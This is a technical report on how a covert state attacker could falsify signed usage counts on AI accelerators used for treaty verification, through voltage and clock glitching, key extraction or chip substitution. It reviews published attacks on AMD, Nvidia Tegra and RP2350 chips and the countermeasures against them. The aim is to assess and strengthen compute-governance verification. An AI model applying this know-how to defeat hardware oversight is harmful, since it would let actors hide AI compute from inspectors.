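# Invasive and fault-injection attacks on AI accelerator usage meters and attestation keys

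## The usage record, the signing key and the attacker

Companies and governments train and run large AI models on processors called AI accelerators, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would require these chips to record their own use, so that one state could check whether another had kept to an agreed limit. The record consists of a usage count, kept by circuitry on the chip, and a digital signature, which the chip computes with a secret key stored inside it. The inspected state owns the chip that holds both the count and the key, and can take it to a laboratory. An invasive attack opens the chip's package to reach them. A fault-injection attack disturbs the chip while it runs to make it compute something wrong.

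Suppose a chip leaves a data centre with a signed count of 1,204 powered hours, travels to a second site in a crate, and must show the same count when inspectors there switch it on. If someone diverted the crate and ran the chip for sixty hours in an undeclared cluster, an intact meter would read 1,264 on arrival, but the attacker wants it to read 1,204. Even an honest owner's chip cannot match exactly, because inspectors have to power it to read the count, and some counter designs round up at every start. The two sides would have to agree on a small allowance beforehand, and the check would miss any undeclared use that fits within it.

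The journey matters because other safeguards are weakest then. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for continuous on-site verification of total chip usage at declared clusters. If the treaty body judges the available methods too weak, operators must power the hardware off, and inspectors or other approved mechanisms then continually verify that it stays off. The drafters expect to need some combination of cameras, in-person inspectors and on-chip mechanisms. An aircraft hold may have neither camera nor inspector, so verification there would depend more on the on-chip mechanism. All this is still hypothetical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026), a feasibility survey, placed international proposals of this type at the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

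### What the signed report contains

The arrival report in this scenario holds the chip's identity (ID), a random number that the inspector has just chosen (N), the count (C) and a measurement of the firmware, the low-level software that the chip loads when it starts (M). The chip signs all four together:

σ = Sign(sk, [ID, N, C, M])

Here sk is the private half of a key pair. Anyone with the public half can check the signature σ, but nobody can feasibly compute a valid σ without sk. A statement about a chip's identity and state, signed by the chip itself, is called an attestation, and sk is the attestation key. The inspector accepts the chip if σ verifies under the public key that a register lists for ID, N is the number she sent, M is on a list of approved firmware, and C equals 1,204 to within the allowance.

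The identity field is weak evidence without the signature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists basic serial numbers as not robust against an adversary, and suggests tying a chip's identity to a private key or to a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a secret value from random manufacturing variations. Nvidia's H100, the accelerator with the best-documented attestation system, uses a key. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed that system from patents, driver code and experiments on a working machine. They describe a chain of five certificates from the chip's attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifying software uses its own trusted copy of the root, so a compromised driver cannot supply a false one. If the whole chain checks out, the inspector has good grounds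 to believe that the signing key belongs to a particular chip that Nvidia made, but the certificates do not establish that it is the chip being inspected.

The random number N guards against the easiest fraud, which is replaying an old report. At departure the chip produced a genuine report with a count of 1,204, and the attacker has probably kept a copy. Without a fresh number in the report, he could present that copy at the other end. Because the inspector picks N on arrival, a valid signature over N must have been made after that. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), Nvidia's own white paper, specifies a number of at least 128 bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, too many to collect answers in advance. In Nvidia's commercial scheme its software kit generates the number, but an inspector would want to generate it on equipment she brought herself.

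The firmware measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the software changes. The inspector compares it with a reference value. A match shows that the chip started with approved code, and therefore that approved code fetched the count and passed it on for signing. But approved code may contain mistakes. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) point out this limit for the H100's start-up checks in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, an earlier version of their study. The measurement also covers only what the chip loaded at start-up, so it does not change if someone makes the chip misbehave for an instant minutes later.

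The remaining field, the count, matters most to everyone and has the least support. The signature shows that the number 1,204 reached the signing circuit and that nobody has altered it since, but not how the number got there. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes more generally that a cryptographic module may work faultlessly on corrupted input and still produce worthless output.

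### The key, the root of trust and the register

The root of trust is the small part of a chip that starts first, checks the firmware and protects the keys. Every later stage of start-up depends on it. In Gu and colleagues' reconstruction, the H100's start-up begins with a separate controller on the circuit board (if the board has one) and a security processor on the GPU. These authenticate the security processor's firmware. The chain then continues through the processor that manages the GPU to another secure processor, called SEC2. Each stage runs only firmware signed by Nvidia.

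The H100 uses two keys instead of the one in the scenario above. Nvidia burns a private identity key into fuses on each chip during manufacture. At every full reset, the chip derives its attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of the firmware, and the identity key signs the attestation key's certificate. A useful side effect is that different firmware leads to a different attestation key.

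Public documents don't make clear exactly where on the chip the signing happens. The security processor produces the attestation according to an Nvidia conference talk, but SEC2 does according to Nvidia's patents. Gu and colleagues conclude that the discrepancy doesn't affect security, since both engines are inside the trusted boundary. That seems right for a cloud customer worried about a prying host, but the location matters a good deal to anyone judging how hard it would be to open the chip and find the key.

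The inspector also needs a register that pairs each chip's identity with its public key. O'Gara and colleagues propose one linked to an ownership record. Ansari describes a fuller version, similar to nuclear material accounting, that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction, and rates it as achievable in the near term. The register must also list withdrawn keys. Nvidia's verifier checks an online service for withdrawals, and Nertney notes that a site without an outside connection can verify locally but may rely on outdated withdrawal information. This is a nuisance for inspectors, who will often work at sites with closed networks.

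How the key got into the chip affects how far the register can be trusted. O'Gara and colleagues consider it safest for the chip to generate its own key pair, so that the private key never exists anywhere else. The weaker alternative is to generate the private key outside the chip, copy it in and delete the original. Nertney writes that Nvidia keeps the public key and destroys all copies of the private one during manufacture, which implies that copies existed for a time. A state that distrusts the manufacturer, or the manufacturer's government, has to trust that every copy was destroyed.

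### Meters and the ways to store a count

A usage meter is circuitry that counts what a chip has done. Powered hours are one possible measure. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on earlier work at the RAND Corporation, list energy, clock cycles, arithmetic operations, and traffic to memory or to other chips. Powered hours cannot distinguish a busy chip from an idle one. That would be a problem in a running data centre, but it hardly matters for a chip in storage, which should not be powered at all. A second measure still helps, because an attacker has to falsify both consistently. If the hour count is still 1,204 but the clock-cycle count has risen by sixty hours' worth, something is wrong.

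The meter must feed a monotonic counter, a stored number that can rise but is designed never to fall, even when power is lost. Preserving the count through a power loss is awkward to engineer, and the options for doing so have quite different weaknesses.

Battery-backed memory is the fastest. It uses ordinary static memory (SRAM), which accepts a new value almost instantly and does not wear out in use. But SRAM loses its contents without power, so the chip needs a small battery, and cutting the battery erases the count. A careful design would treat a missing count as a violation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest something close to this for the batteries inside protective enclosures, with total loss of power triggering the same response as tampering. However, this makes an honest owner with a flat battery look like a cheat. They also point out that even a small rate of false alerts becomes a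 burden in a cluster of thousands of chips.

Flash memory holds its contents without power, and O'Gara and colleagues regard it as a likely candidate for storing the usage count. However, it is slow to write and wears out with frequent writing, so it cannot keep up with an exact tally of arithmetic operations. They compromise by keeping the running value in SRAM, copying it to flash at intervals such as once an hour, and adding a capacitor that stores just enough energy to save the last value when the power fails. A simpler design omits the capacitor and rounds the count up at each start. Flash is fast enough to record powered hours, which grow by at most 8,760 a year. But flash cells can be erased, so only the surrounding logic prevents the count from being lowered.

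A fuse counter is physically one-way because the chip burns one fuse for each step of the count, and no ordinary operation can restore a burned fuse. In antifuse memory, writing a bit makes a permanent connection instead of breaking one. O'Gara and colleagues think this kind of counting is practical only for rare events whose count stays low, such as licence activations, and the arithmetic for powered hours supports this. If an accelerator serves for three years, one fuse per hour means up to 26,280 fuses. One fuse per day of running needs at most 1,095, but the record is coarse. At 1,204 hours the chip has burned fifty fuses and is four hours into its fifty-first day, so it can run for another twenty hours before it burns the next fuse. If the chip loses its count of the part-day whenever the power goes off, the owner can keep restarting it before each day is complete and never burn another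 fuse. O'Gara and colleagues warn designers about deliberately timed power loss for this sort of reason. Burning a fuse at every start would prevent this, but it would also use up a fuse at each honest restart, including the one the inspector needs.

A mixed design looks more promising than any of these alone. It would store the hours in flash and use a row of fuses to record a coarse minimum that the hours could not credibly fall below. But fuses protect only what they have already recorded. Another circuit has to control when each fuse is burned, and another has to read the row.

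### What present accelerators have

Today's accelerators already contain most of the components of a usage meter, but nobody has combined them into one that could withstand attacks by the chip's owner.

Gu and colleagues extracted attestation reports from a working H100 and found 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration, and a block identifying the driver and firmware versions. The H100 therefore already provides the attestation half, which consists of an identity, a random number, a firmware measurement and a signature, but their description doesn't include a usage count.

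A limited form of the counting half exists too. According to Ansari, the H100 has performance counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power consumption and traffic over its main links. Engineers included them to find bottlenecks in software. O'Gara and colleagues note that users can control and reset them directly, and Ansari rates adapted counters as the weakest approach against an adversary because firmware interfaces give access to them. The two halves also conflict. The H100's full confidential mode shields a cloud customer's code and data from the machine's owner. Nertney said in 2023 that Nvidia disables the performance counters in this mode because they could reveal what the customer is doing. A meter adapted from these counters would need a protected path to the signing circuit that does not expose this information.

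In April 2026 Ansari rated on-chip metering "requires R&D", which on his scale means technically plausible but without a working prototype. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop it, and about four more years before enough of the new chips were in use. One proposed design places a dedicated processor inside a protective enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. This is easier to harden but gives the attacker a single target. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks over the chip, each of which checks for permission to operate, because a physical attack on one point might defeat a firmware-based mechanism. According to Ansari, a block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use some 400 million, or half a percent of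 the 80 billion on an H100. However, no common enclosure protects the blocks, and it is hard to say which design would cost a laboratory more to defeat.

Nvidia did not set out to protect the existing keys from an owner with a laboratory. Nertney lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. So do Gu and colleagues, who add that modern packaging has so many layers and such dense connections that anyone who opens and probes the chip is likely to destroy it. The 2025 version of their paper adds that the H100 does not encrypt data in the memory inside its package, because its security model assumes that nobody will access the package's interior. Aarne, Fist and Withers observe more generally in *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) that commercial versions of these technologies do not typically have to face a well-resourced attacker who holds the hardware.

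Excluding physical attacks from scope does not show whether the H100 can resist them. It may be very hard to attack physically. The published research mostly concerns smart cards, microcontrollers and other low-power devices, whereas an AI accelerator, as O'Gara and colleagues stress, draws hundreds of watts, runs at gigahertz speeds and combines several pieces of silicon in one package. Smaller features and more layers of metal make a given wire harder to find and reach, but they also make it harder for an inspector to find what someone has changed.

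### Five ways to a false count

An attacker who wants the arrival report to read 1,204 has five aims to choose from.

| Aim | Where the falsehood enters | What happens at a later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the counting | At the meter, which misses the hidden hours | The count stays low, with nothing further to do |
| Lower the stored count | In the counter, after the hidden hours | The count stays low |
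| Make the genuine chip sign a false value | Between the counter and the signing circuit | The true 1,264 reappears unless the attacker repeats the trick |
| Copy the attestation key | Outside the chip altogether | Whoever has the key can sign any count at any time |
| Substitute another chip | At the handover | Depends on what stands behind the substitute |

In the first four cases, the signature verifies, the random number matches and the firmware measurement can be correct. Better cryptography does not help much, because none of these cases involves breaking it.

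A substitute chip has to use the declared chip's identity, because a different genuine chip would carry its own and fail the check against the register. The obvious way is to load a copied key into the substitute. O'Gara and colleagues describe this attack on systems that verify a chip's location, where putting the key in a second chip allows the first to be anywhere. Without a copied key, a dummy in the crate could pass the inspector's challenge on to the real chip at a hidden site and return its answer. But the real chip's count rises as soon as it does any work there, so the deception works for one reading and fails at the next. An attacker could also make a partial substitution by moving a genuine security component onto other hardware. Taking graphics boards apart and rebuilding them appears to be an established trade. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly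 lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. They propose pairing components so that each works only with its partner.

An attacker can use fault injection or invasive methods. Fault injection leaves the package more or less intact. Its best-known form is glitching, which briefly disturbs the supply voltage or the clock signal that paces the chip's operations. It is suited to attacks that need only a momentary error, such as a skipped increment or a wrong value on its way to the signature. Invasive attacks start with decapsulation, the removal of packaging material to expose the silicon die. The attacker can then read or drive internal wires with fine contacts (microprobing), or alter the circuit itself with a focused ion beam (FIB), an instrument that images, cuts and deposits material at chip scale. Invasive methods can reach further, in principle as far as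 the key or the counter, but they leave more physical traces. O'Gara and colleagues observe that focused ion beams and electron microscopes are becoming cheaper, and that chip makers need the same methods to analyse failures in their own chips. A state with a serious chip industry therefore already has the equipment and the people to use it.

### What a covert attacker needs

How much these attacks worry an inspector depends on how much the attacker minds being caught. Aarne and colleagues distinguish three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues adopt. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and are indifferent to discovery.

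The journey with the crate belongs to the covert setting, in which a state will spend heavily to cheat but wants to stay inside the agreement while it does so. The signed record is most useful against this kind of attacker. A government that no longer cares about being caught has no need to forge the count, because it can keep the chips and turn the inspectors away. An owner who will not spend much is unlikely to run a laboratory to forge it, so ordinary seals may be enough. A state's setting can also change. If it has decided to break out of the agreement next month, it may accept risks now that it would have refused a year ago.

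A technical success in the laboratory is not enough for such an attacker, because the chip must still respond to the inspector's checks and, in most cases, return to useful service. The likely destruction that Gu and colleagues mention is therefore a serious obstacle, but not an absolute one. Accelerators also fail in ordinary use, so a few dead chips in a large consignment would not prove tampering. The attacker can also practise on unregistered chips, breaking as many as he likes before he touches a declared one.

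The chip must also arrive without marks that inspectors would find. Inspectors can find more if they have a baseline record, a set of measurements of that particular chip taken before departure, to compare it with. The baseline won't reveal alterations made before the measurements, because the altered chip will match them. This limitation most helps an attacker who wants to stop the counting, since the alteration could be made years before the chip is shipped.

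The attacker must fit both the work on each chip and the hidden computing, which is the purpose of the attack, into the time a plausible journey would take. Preparation does not count against this limit. A team may need two years to develop an attack, but the deadline applies only to the work that then remains on each chip. An attack that does not require touching the chip during the journey is not subject to the limit at all, which is part of the appeal of copying keys in advance.

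Finally, the method has to work on many chips. Sixty stolen hours on one accelerator are useless to a state. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what frontier developers use for training, and even a much smaller project would need thousands of chips. Defenders therefore fear a class break, an attack that, once developed, works cheaply on every chip of the same design. Giving each chip a different key offers some protection, because a stolen key can sign only for its own chip, but a flaw in the circuit that guards the keys would be common to all the chips. O'Gara and colleagues would limit the damage by varying designs, so that one successful attack compromises only a fraction of all chips. They also expect the normal replacement of chips every two or three years to make attackers start over. That expectation may not hold in the treaty scenario, because an agreement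 that slowed AI development would probably also slow the replacement of chips, and attackers would have longer to study the designs in service.

### Resistant, evident, responding

Authors use the labels for protective measures loosely. A tamper-resistant chip or package makes tampering more expensive but not impossible; O'Gara and colleagues describe it as a measure that some attackers can't afford to defeat but at least one relevant attacker can. A tamper-evident one leaves signs of tampering that an inspector can find. A tamper-responding one detects the attempt and acts on it, for example by erasing its keys. O'Gara and colleagues use "tamper-proof" to mean that no relevant attacker could succeed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses "tamper-proof" for an enclosure that destroys the chip when someone breaks it open, although that is a tamper-responding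 design.

An attacker who must not be caught has to defeat tamper evidence as well as the protection itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes tamper-proof measuring devices as much more technically challenging than tamper-evident ones that inspectors examine afterwards. Ansari argues on similar grounds that hardware for AI agreements should aim for tamper-evident assurance, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, rather than absolute assurance. O'Gara and colleagues are less comfortable with this because they see a clear limit to how thorough on-site inspection can be, and they would prefer measures that stop the attack. Their definition of tamper-evident also requires that an inspector be able to notice the attack quickly and cheaply. Damage visible only under an electron microscope would fail that test, although an inspector allowed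 to take a few chips to a laboratory could still find it.

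## Voltage and clock glitching

Glitching briefly disturbs a chip's supply voltage or clock. It is the cheapest of the attacks on a usage record and alters the chip least. *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (Joy, Soh and colleagues, 2024) reports that security researchers began using the method in the late 1990s, starting with smart cards, including those in pay-television boxes. Card makers responded with sensors and other countermeasures. In 2021, two studies from the Technical University of Berlin showed that some makers of much larger processors had not added such protections.

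### Why a disturbed chip makes mistakes

A digital chip works in steps set by its clock. At each tick, small storage circuits called registers capture a value and pass it to the logic that follows. The logic needs time to settle on a result, which must then hold steady for a short set-up time before the next tick, when another register captures it. The chip computes correctly as long as every path between two registers satisfies this condition:

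clock period ≥ register delay + logic delay + set-up time

For example, a chip that runs at one gigahertz has a clock period of 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). On one path, the register might need 60 picoseconds to output its value, the logic 750 and the set-up time 40, for a total of 850, which leaves 150 to spare. Transistors pass less current when the supply voltage falls, so they take longer to switch the circuits they drive. If a brief dip slows the whole path by 25%, the total rises to about 1,063 picoseconds and the next tick comes about 63 picoseconds too early. The register then captures the logic's output at that instant, which may be the old value or a half-finished one. Once the voltage recovers, the chip computes correctly again but uses the wrong value as input.

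A shorter path that normally takes 600 picoseconds would take 750 under the same dip, still well within the clock period. The 850-picosecond path fails only if it slows by more than about 18%. The attacker therefore has to find a dip deep enough to cause a useful fault but not so deep that the whole chip crashes. *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures*, by the security firm IOActive, reports that in tests of a small microcontroller, the useful faults lay along the boundary between glitches that had no effect and glitches that crashed the chip.

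A clock glitch violates the same condition by shortening the clock cycle instead of slowing the path. The path still takes 850 picoseconds, but the attacker inserts an extra tick after 800, so the result arrives 50 picoseconds late. Joy and colleagues consider precision the main advantage of this method, since the attacker can choose the exact clock cycle to disturb. But the attacker needs access to an external clock signal, and Synacktiv's *How to voltage fault injection* notes that an internal clock often rules the method out. Voltage glitching works on more chips, but the supply feeds a whole region of the chip at once, so the attacker controls when the fault happens but has little control over where.

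### From a wrong value to a false count

The effect of an error depends on what the chip was doing at the time. *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* (Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi, 2023) lists four possible effects on a processor: it skips an instruction, fetches corrupted data, misreads an instruction or writes back a wrong result. The attacks in the paper relied on skipping instructions.

An attacker can defeat a firmware check without breaking the cryptography by making the processor skip an instruction. At start-up, the root of trust verifies the signature on the next piece of firmware and then either continues or stops. The verification may involve millions of operations, but the final decision can depend on one or two instructions. If the processor skips the instruction that would make it stop, it runs the firmware even though the check failed. The attacker then controls the code that fetches the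 usage count and passes it on for signing.

An attacker can also glitch the count itself. To record each hour, a simple meter reads the stored number, adds one and writes the result back. A fault in any of these operations permanently loses that hour. However, hiding sixty hours would take sixty successful faults, and each failed attempt could crash the chip in the middle of a training run. An attacker could not suppress a count of clock cycles this way, because it advances about a billion times a second.

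Glitching the chip once per start would take less effort, and could either leave the meter switched off or load firmware that ignores it. A single fault during an inspection could also change the reading just before the chip signs it. But the attacker would need his equipment attached to the chip while the inspector watched, and a failed attempt might crash the chip. Start-up is therefore the natural target, because the attacker can work in private and try as often as he likes. All the voltage attacks on complete products described below targeted start-up code or a restart.

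### Two attacks from 2021

AMD's server processors contain a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which serves as their root of trust and holds the keys for a feature that encrypts cloud customers' memory and attests to the state of the machine. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) made this processor accept firmware signed with their own key. They attached a hobbyist microcontroller to the server's motherboard and used it to make the board's voltage regulator briefly lower the supply voltage. The microcontroller cost about $30, and a device for rewriting the firmware memory cost about $12. The $42 total excludes the server, an ordinary computer and soldering tools. The attack also relied on years of earlier research, in which Buhren and others had worked out how the secure processor starts.

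The researchers attacked one processor from each of three generations (Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3), the only generations that supported the feature at the time. Even with tuned settings, only about one attempt in 500 to 800 succeeded. But the equipment reset the chip and tried again about every three seconds, so the average time to success ranged from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. The researchers' code read out the secrets from which each chip derives its endorsement keys, AMD's name for attestation keys. As proof, they signed the title of their paper and published the signatures, which anyone can verify with public keys from AMD's servers.

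AMD had already changed its key scheme to limit this kind of damage. In the newer version, which the Zen 3 chip used, the key depends on the firmware's version numbers, so an update should make a stolen key obsolete. Buhren and Krachenfels got around this by extracting the initial secret used to calculate the key, which let them derive the chip's key for every combination of versions. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement. The researchers saw no easy remedy for chips already in use and proposed changes for future ones. Their result covers the processors of 2021 and does not show whether AMD's later generations are vulnerable.

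The other Berlin study, *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021), attacked Nvidia's Tegra X2, a much smaller chip than an accelerator. The Tegra X2, introduced in 2016, combines several processor cores with a small GPU, and car makers have used it in driver-assistance and entertainment systems. The researchers used a transistor to short-circuit the chip's power supply for an instant and timed the short with a programmable logic board. They describe the equipment as cheap and readily available but give no total price. They had to remove capacitors from the circuit board and solder the transistor in place, but they did not open the chip.

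Nvidia had left a test mode in the X2's permanent start-up code that runs unsigned programs, and had disabled it in shipped products with fuses. The attack disturbed the code that checks the fuses, without altering the fuses themselves, and the chip entered the test mode. This weakness matters for any meter that counts by burning fuses, because the chip can misread them even when no one has altered them. Automated equipment took about eight hours to find the first working glitch. After that, the researchers could enter the test mode within ten seconds, and usually within two. They then read out the start-up code and the keys that decrypt later stages.

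Bittner and colleagues point out that these waits are short enough for a small implant on the board to repeat the glitch at every start without a noticeable delay. Such an implant would suit an attacker who has to keep a meter off across many restarts, although inspectors might find it.

Nvidia reproduced the experiments and confirmed that the X2 and earlier Tegra chips were vulnerable. It also said that all newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures. Bittner and colleagues found some independent support for this in leaked start-up code for the Tegra X1+, a revised version of the X2's predecessor. The code contained most of the software countermeasures they recommend, none of which the X2 had.

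### A chip designed to resist glitching

The RP2350, a microcontroller that Raspberry Pi released in August 2024, is a better test of modern defences. Its designers built in protection against fault injection, and the company then offered $10,000 to anyone who could extract a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory (Raspberry Pi, *Security through transparency*). Nobody succeeded in the first month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It received four valid entries, and Hextree, a firm it had hired to evaluate the chip, found a fifth attack. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) presents all five. Two used voltage glitches, and the other three used a laser, electromagnetic pulses and a focused ion beam.

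The chip has four glitch detectors. According to IOActive, each contains two one-bit storage circuits that should always agree, and a disturbance that flips only one raises the alarm immediately. One circuit also has a deliberate delay in its loop, so if a disturbance flips both, they disagree at the next tick. According to the chip's datasheet, quoted in *RP2350 as a Controlled Glitching Platform*, the detectors sense a loss of timing margin, which was the spare 150 picoseconds in the earlier example. When an armed detector raises an alarm, the chip resets.

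IOActive measured how well the detectors worked against voltage glitches. They detected no glitches at the two lowest of their four sensitivity settings. Almost 7% of attempts changed the program's behaviour undetected at the third setting, and about one in 625,000 did at the highest. IOActive could make about 30 attempts a second, so an undetected success at the highest setting would take less than six hours on average. But it was attacking its own test program, which repeated the vulnerable instruction every few clock cycles and signalled when to glitch. IOActive thinks an attacker using this technique alone might need several months against a real product that also had software countermeasures.

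Neither of the contest's voltage attacks had to defeat the detectors directly. Aedan Cullen disturbed the separate supply of the one-time-programmable memory, which the detectors do not monitor. The designers had foreseen power faults there, so the chip reads a known test value close to each security setting, and a loss of power should make that value wrong. But when Cullen cut the power just after such a read, the memory kept returning the last value it had delivered, and the chip treated the test value as its security settings. That value happened to switch disabled processor cores back on and allow debugging, whatever settings the owner had stored.

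Marius Muench glitched the main supply during a restart, which made the chip skip an instruction and then run his unverified code. The chip's glitch detectors monitored this supply, but according to the slides by Muench and colleagues, the detectors were calibrated for the chip's normal clock, and the start-up code under attack ran from a slower one. The software also had a gap, because the routine that received the restart command was protected against faults but the next routine did not check the values passed to it.

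Raspberry Pi's account gives no equipment costs for these attacks. Muench describes his attack as a months-long project with many dead ends, so skilled labour was probably the larger expense. Raspberry Pi fixed both flaws in later revisions of the chip and lowered its estimate of how effective its detectors are. Still, IOActive rates the RP2350 as possibly one of the most secure general-purpose microcontrollers on the market, which suggests that attackers would have broken many comparable chips sooner.

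### What the defences can do

A voltage sensor can detect a glitch only on the supply it monitors and only when it takes a measurement. Cullen found a supply without a sensor. Saß and colleagues faced a detector that measured the supply voltage at intervals, and they avoided it by splitting one long dip into two shorter ones with a similar effect. Nvidia has patented an arrangement in which circuits in one supply region of a chip monitor the voltage in another. Both Berlin studies describe the idea as promising but warn that some glitches might still escape a particular detector.

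The chip's response to an alarm also matters. If it only resets, the attacker loses a second or two and can try again. A chip built for treaty verification could instead keep a permanent tally of alarms and include it in the signed report. A covert attacker who needs a thousand attempts would have to explain hundreds of alarms or falsify the tally as well. Chips that are not under attack would also raise a few alarms, so the two sides would have to agree on how many to tolerate.

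An internal clock removes the easiest route to clock glitching. Designers could similarly try to put the voltage regulator out of an attacker's reach by moving it onto the chip. But according to both Berlin studies, electromagnetic pulses can cause faults without any connection to the supply. Encrypting the processor's commands to an external regulator would help even less because, as Buhren and Krachenfels note, an attacker could replace the regulator with their own equipment.

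Software can make each fault less useful to an attacker. Programmers can repeat important checks and count the steps of a routine to confirm that the processor has skipped none. They can also represent "yes" and "no" by values that differ in many bits, so that one flipped bit cannot turn a refusal into an approval. Random delays make it harder to time the glitch. These measures slow the program, but the slowdown should be small for a check that runs once at start-up.

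Buhren and Krachenfels also propose a change that would protect the keys after a successful glitch. The chip would derive its attestation key partly from a hash of the firmware, instead of from a version number that an attacker can set freely. An attacker's firmware would then produce a different key, which couldn't be used to imitate approved firmware. The H100 already does something like this, according to Gu and colleagues' reconstruction. The remaining weak points are the code that computes the hash and the permanent secrets in the fuses. A fault that exposed those secrets would let the attacker calculate the key for approved firmware.

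### How much a second check adds

In theory, repeating a check makes it much harder to defeat. Suppose an attacker can make one attempt per second and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. He needs 1,000 attempts on average, which takes about 17 minutes. If the designer repeats the check, he needs two faults in the same run. If the faults are independent, his chance per attempt is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, and the average wait rises to a million seconds, or about 12 days. The last column below assumes a chip that allows only one attempt every thirty seconds.

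| Faults needed in one run | Chance per attempt | Average wait, one attempt a second | Average wait, one attempt every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 17 minutes | 8 hours |
| Two | 1 in 1 million | 12 days | 347 days |
| Three | 1 in 1 billion | 32 years | 951 years |

Twelve days would be too long for an air shipment but not for a sea voyage. It is an average, so the attack would succeed much sooner on some chips. At one attempt a second, the attacker has about an 8% chance of achieving both faults on a chip in the first 24 hours. With a set of equipment for each chip in a consignment of 1,000, he could expect to succeed on about 80 in the first day.

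The multiplication is valid only if the two faults are independent, and they may not be. One dip can cover both checks if they are close together. When Saß and colleagues tested this on two consecutive instructions, a single wide glitch defeated both in 24% of attempts, while two separate narrow glitches did so in 15%. Two identical checks are also likely to fail under similar conditions, so an attacker who has found the right depth of dip for one has probably found it for the other.

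An attacker who must find two working glitch settings at once by trial and error faces an enormous search. If the attacker can tell on a practice chip which of the two checks has failed, they can search for each setting separately. Saß and colleagues did this against a simulation of a duplicated register, a protection in which the chip stores a critical setting twice, and cut the search to about 2% of the time an exhaustive search took. With the best glitch settings, both faults succeeded together in 21% of attempts.

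They then attacked a commercial NXP microcontroller that uses duplicated registers to protect the settings separating secure from non-secure memory. A complete break required four faults in a single run. The first succeeded in 45% of attempts, the first two together in 2.5%, and the first three in 0.23%. The third fault targeted the duplicate register, so duplication cut the success rate by a factor of about eleven, whereas the idealised calculation would suggest a factor of a thousand. All four faults succeeded about three times in a million attempts according to the paper's text, though its table gives a tenth of that. At their equipment's speed, this meant one complete success in about half a day.

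Another example is a routine Hextree found in the RP2350, which locks parts of the one-time-programmable memory before the chip accepts commands over USB. The lock fails only if two instructions both go wrong, and Raspberry Pi reports that electromagnetic pulses achieved this "with reasonable reliability". Such pulses act on a small area and can miss the chip's glitch detectors, so the result doesn't show that voltage glitches would work as well. But it led Raspberry Pi to conclude that multiple faults are easier to cause than it had estimated, even when the attacker is unsure of the timing.

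Random delays address this weakness, because settings learned in one run no longer fit the next. Saß and colleagues estimate that a random delay of zero to nine clock cycles before each of two checks would make a double fault 100 times less likely. If the faults were otherwise independent, the twelve days in the example would become more than three years. This assumes that the attacker can't observe the delay as it happens, but Hextree found that the random delays in the RP2350 could be measured through side channels, the physical signals that a chip unintentionally gives off as it works.

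### What carries over to AI accelerators

None of these experiments used a data-centre GPU, which should be harder to glitch. A chip that draws 500 watts at about one volt takes about 500 amperes. To keep the voltage steady, its circuit board and package need a lot of capacitance close to the silicon, which also resists a sudden dip. The small transistor that worked on the Tegra X2 would probably have little effect on such a supply. A glitch strong enough to disturb it could also upset thousands of calculations at once, making an isolated, useful error less likely.

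But an attacker may not have to disturb that supply. Although AMD's server processors draw more than 100 watts, Buhren and Krachenfels didn't need to overcome the main cores' supply, because the secure processor had its own. If an accelerator's root of trust has its own small supply, the chip's total power offers little protection. If it shares the main supply, an attack during start-up would come before the chip was under heavy load. Anyone assessing an accelerator would need to know which supplies power its security processors and which of those have sensors.

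Heavy power use also makes detection harder. A large processor's voltage fluctuates with its workload, and a sensor must ignore normal fluctuations while catching a deliberate dip. A sensor that is too sensitive will interrupt legitimate work, but IOActive's measurements show that protection drops quickly at lower sensitivity settings. A root of trust with its own stable power supply would be easier to monitor closely, although the separate supply would also give an attacker a clearer target.

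Clock glitching looks less promising on these chips because they generate their gigahertz clocks internally from a slower reference, and tampering with that reference gives an attacker much less precise control. Early start-up may be an exception if the root of trust runs directly from the reference before the faster clock is ready.

Nvidia knows about the problem. It has a patent on glitch detection, confirmed the Tegra attack before it launched the H100, and says it has hardened later Tegra chips. Some of that work has probably reached its accelerators. However, the company's assurance covered only Tegra, and its description of the H100's security excludes sophisticated physical attacks. The RP2350 also shows that countermeasures alone are weak evidence that a chip is secure. IOActive notes that two independent security firms had tested that chip for months before its release, and outsiders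 still found ways past its defences within five months.

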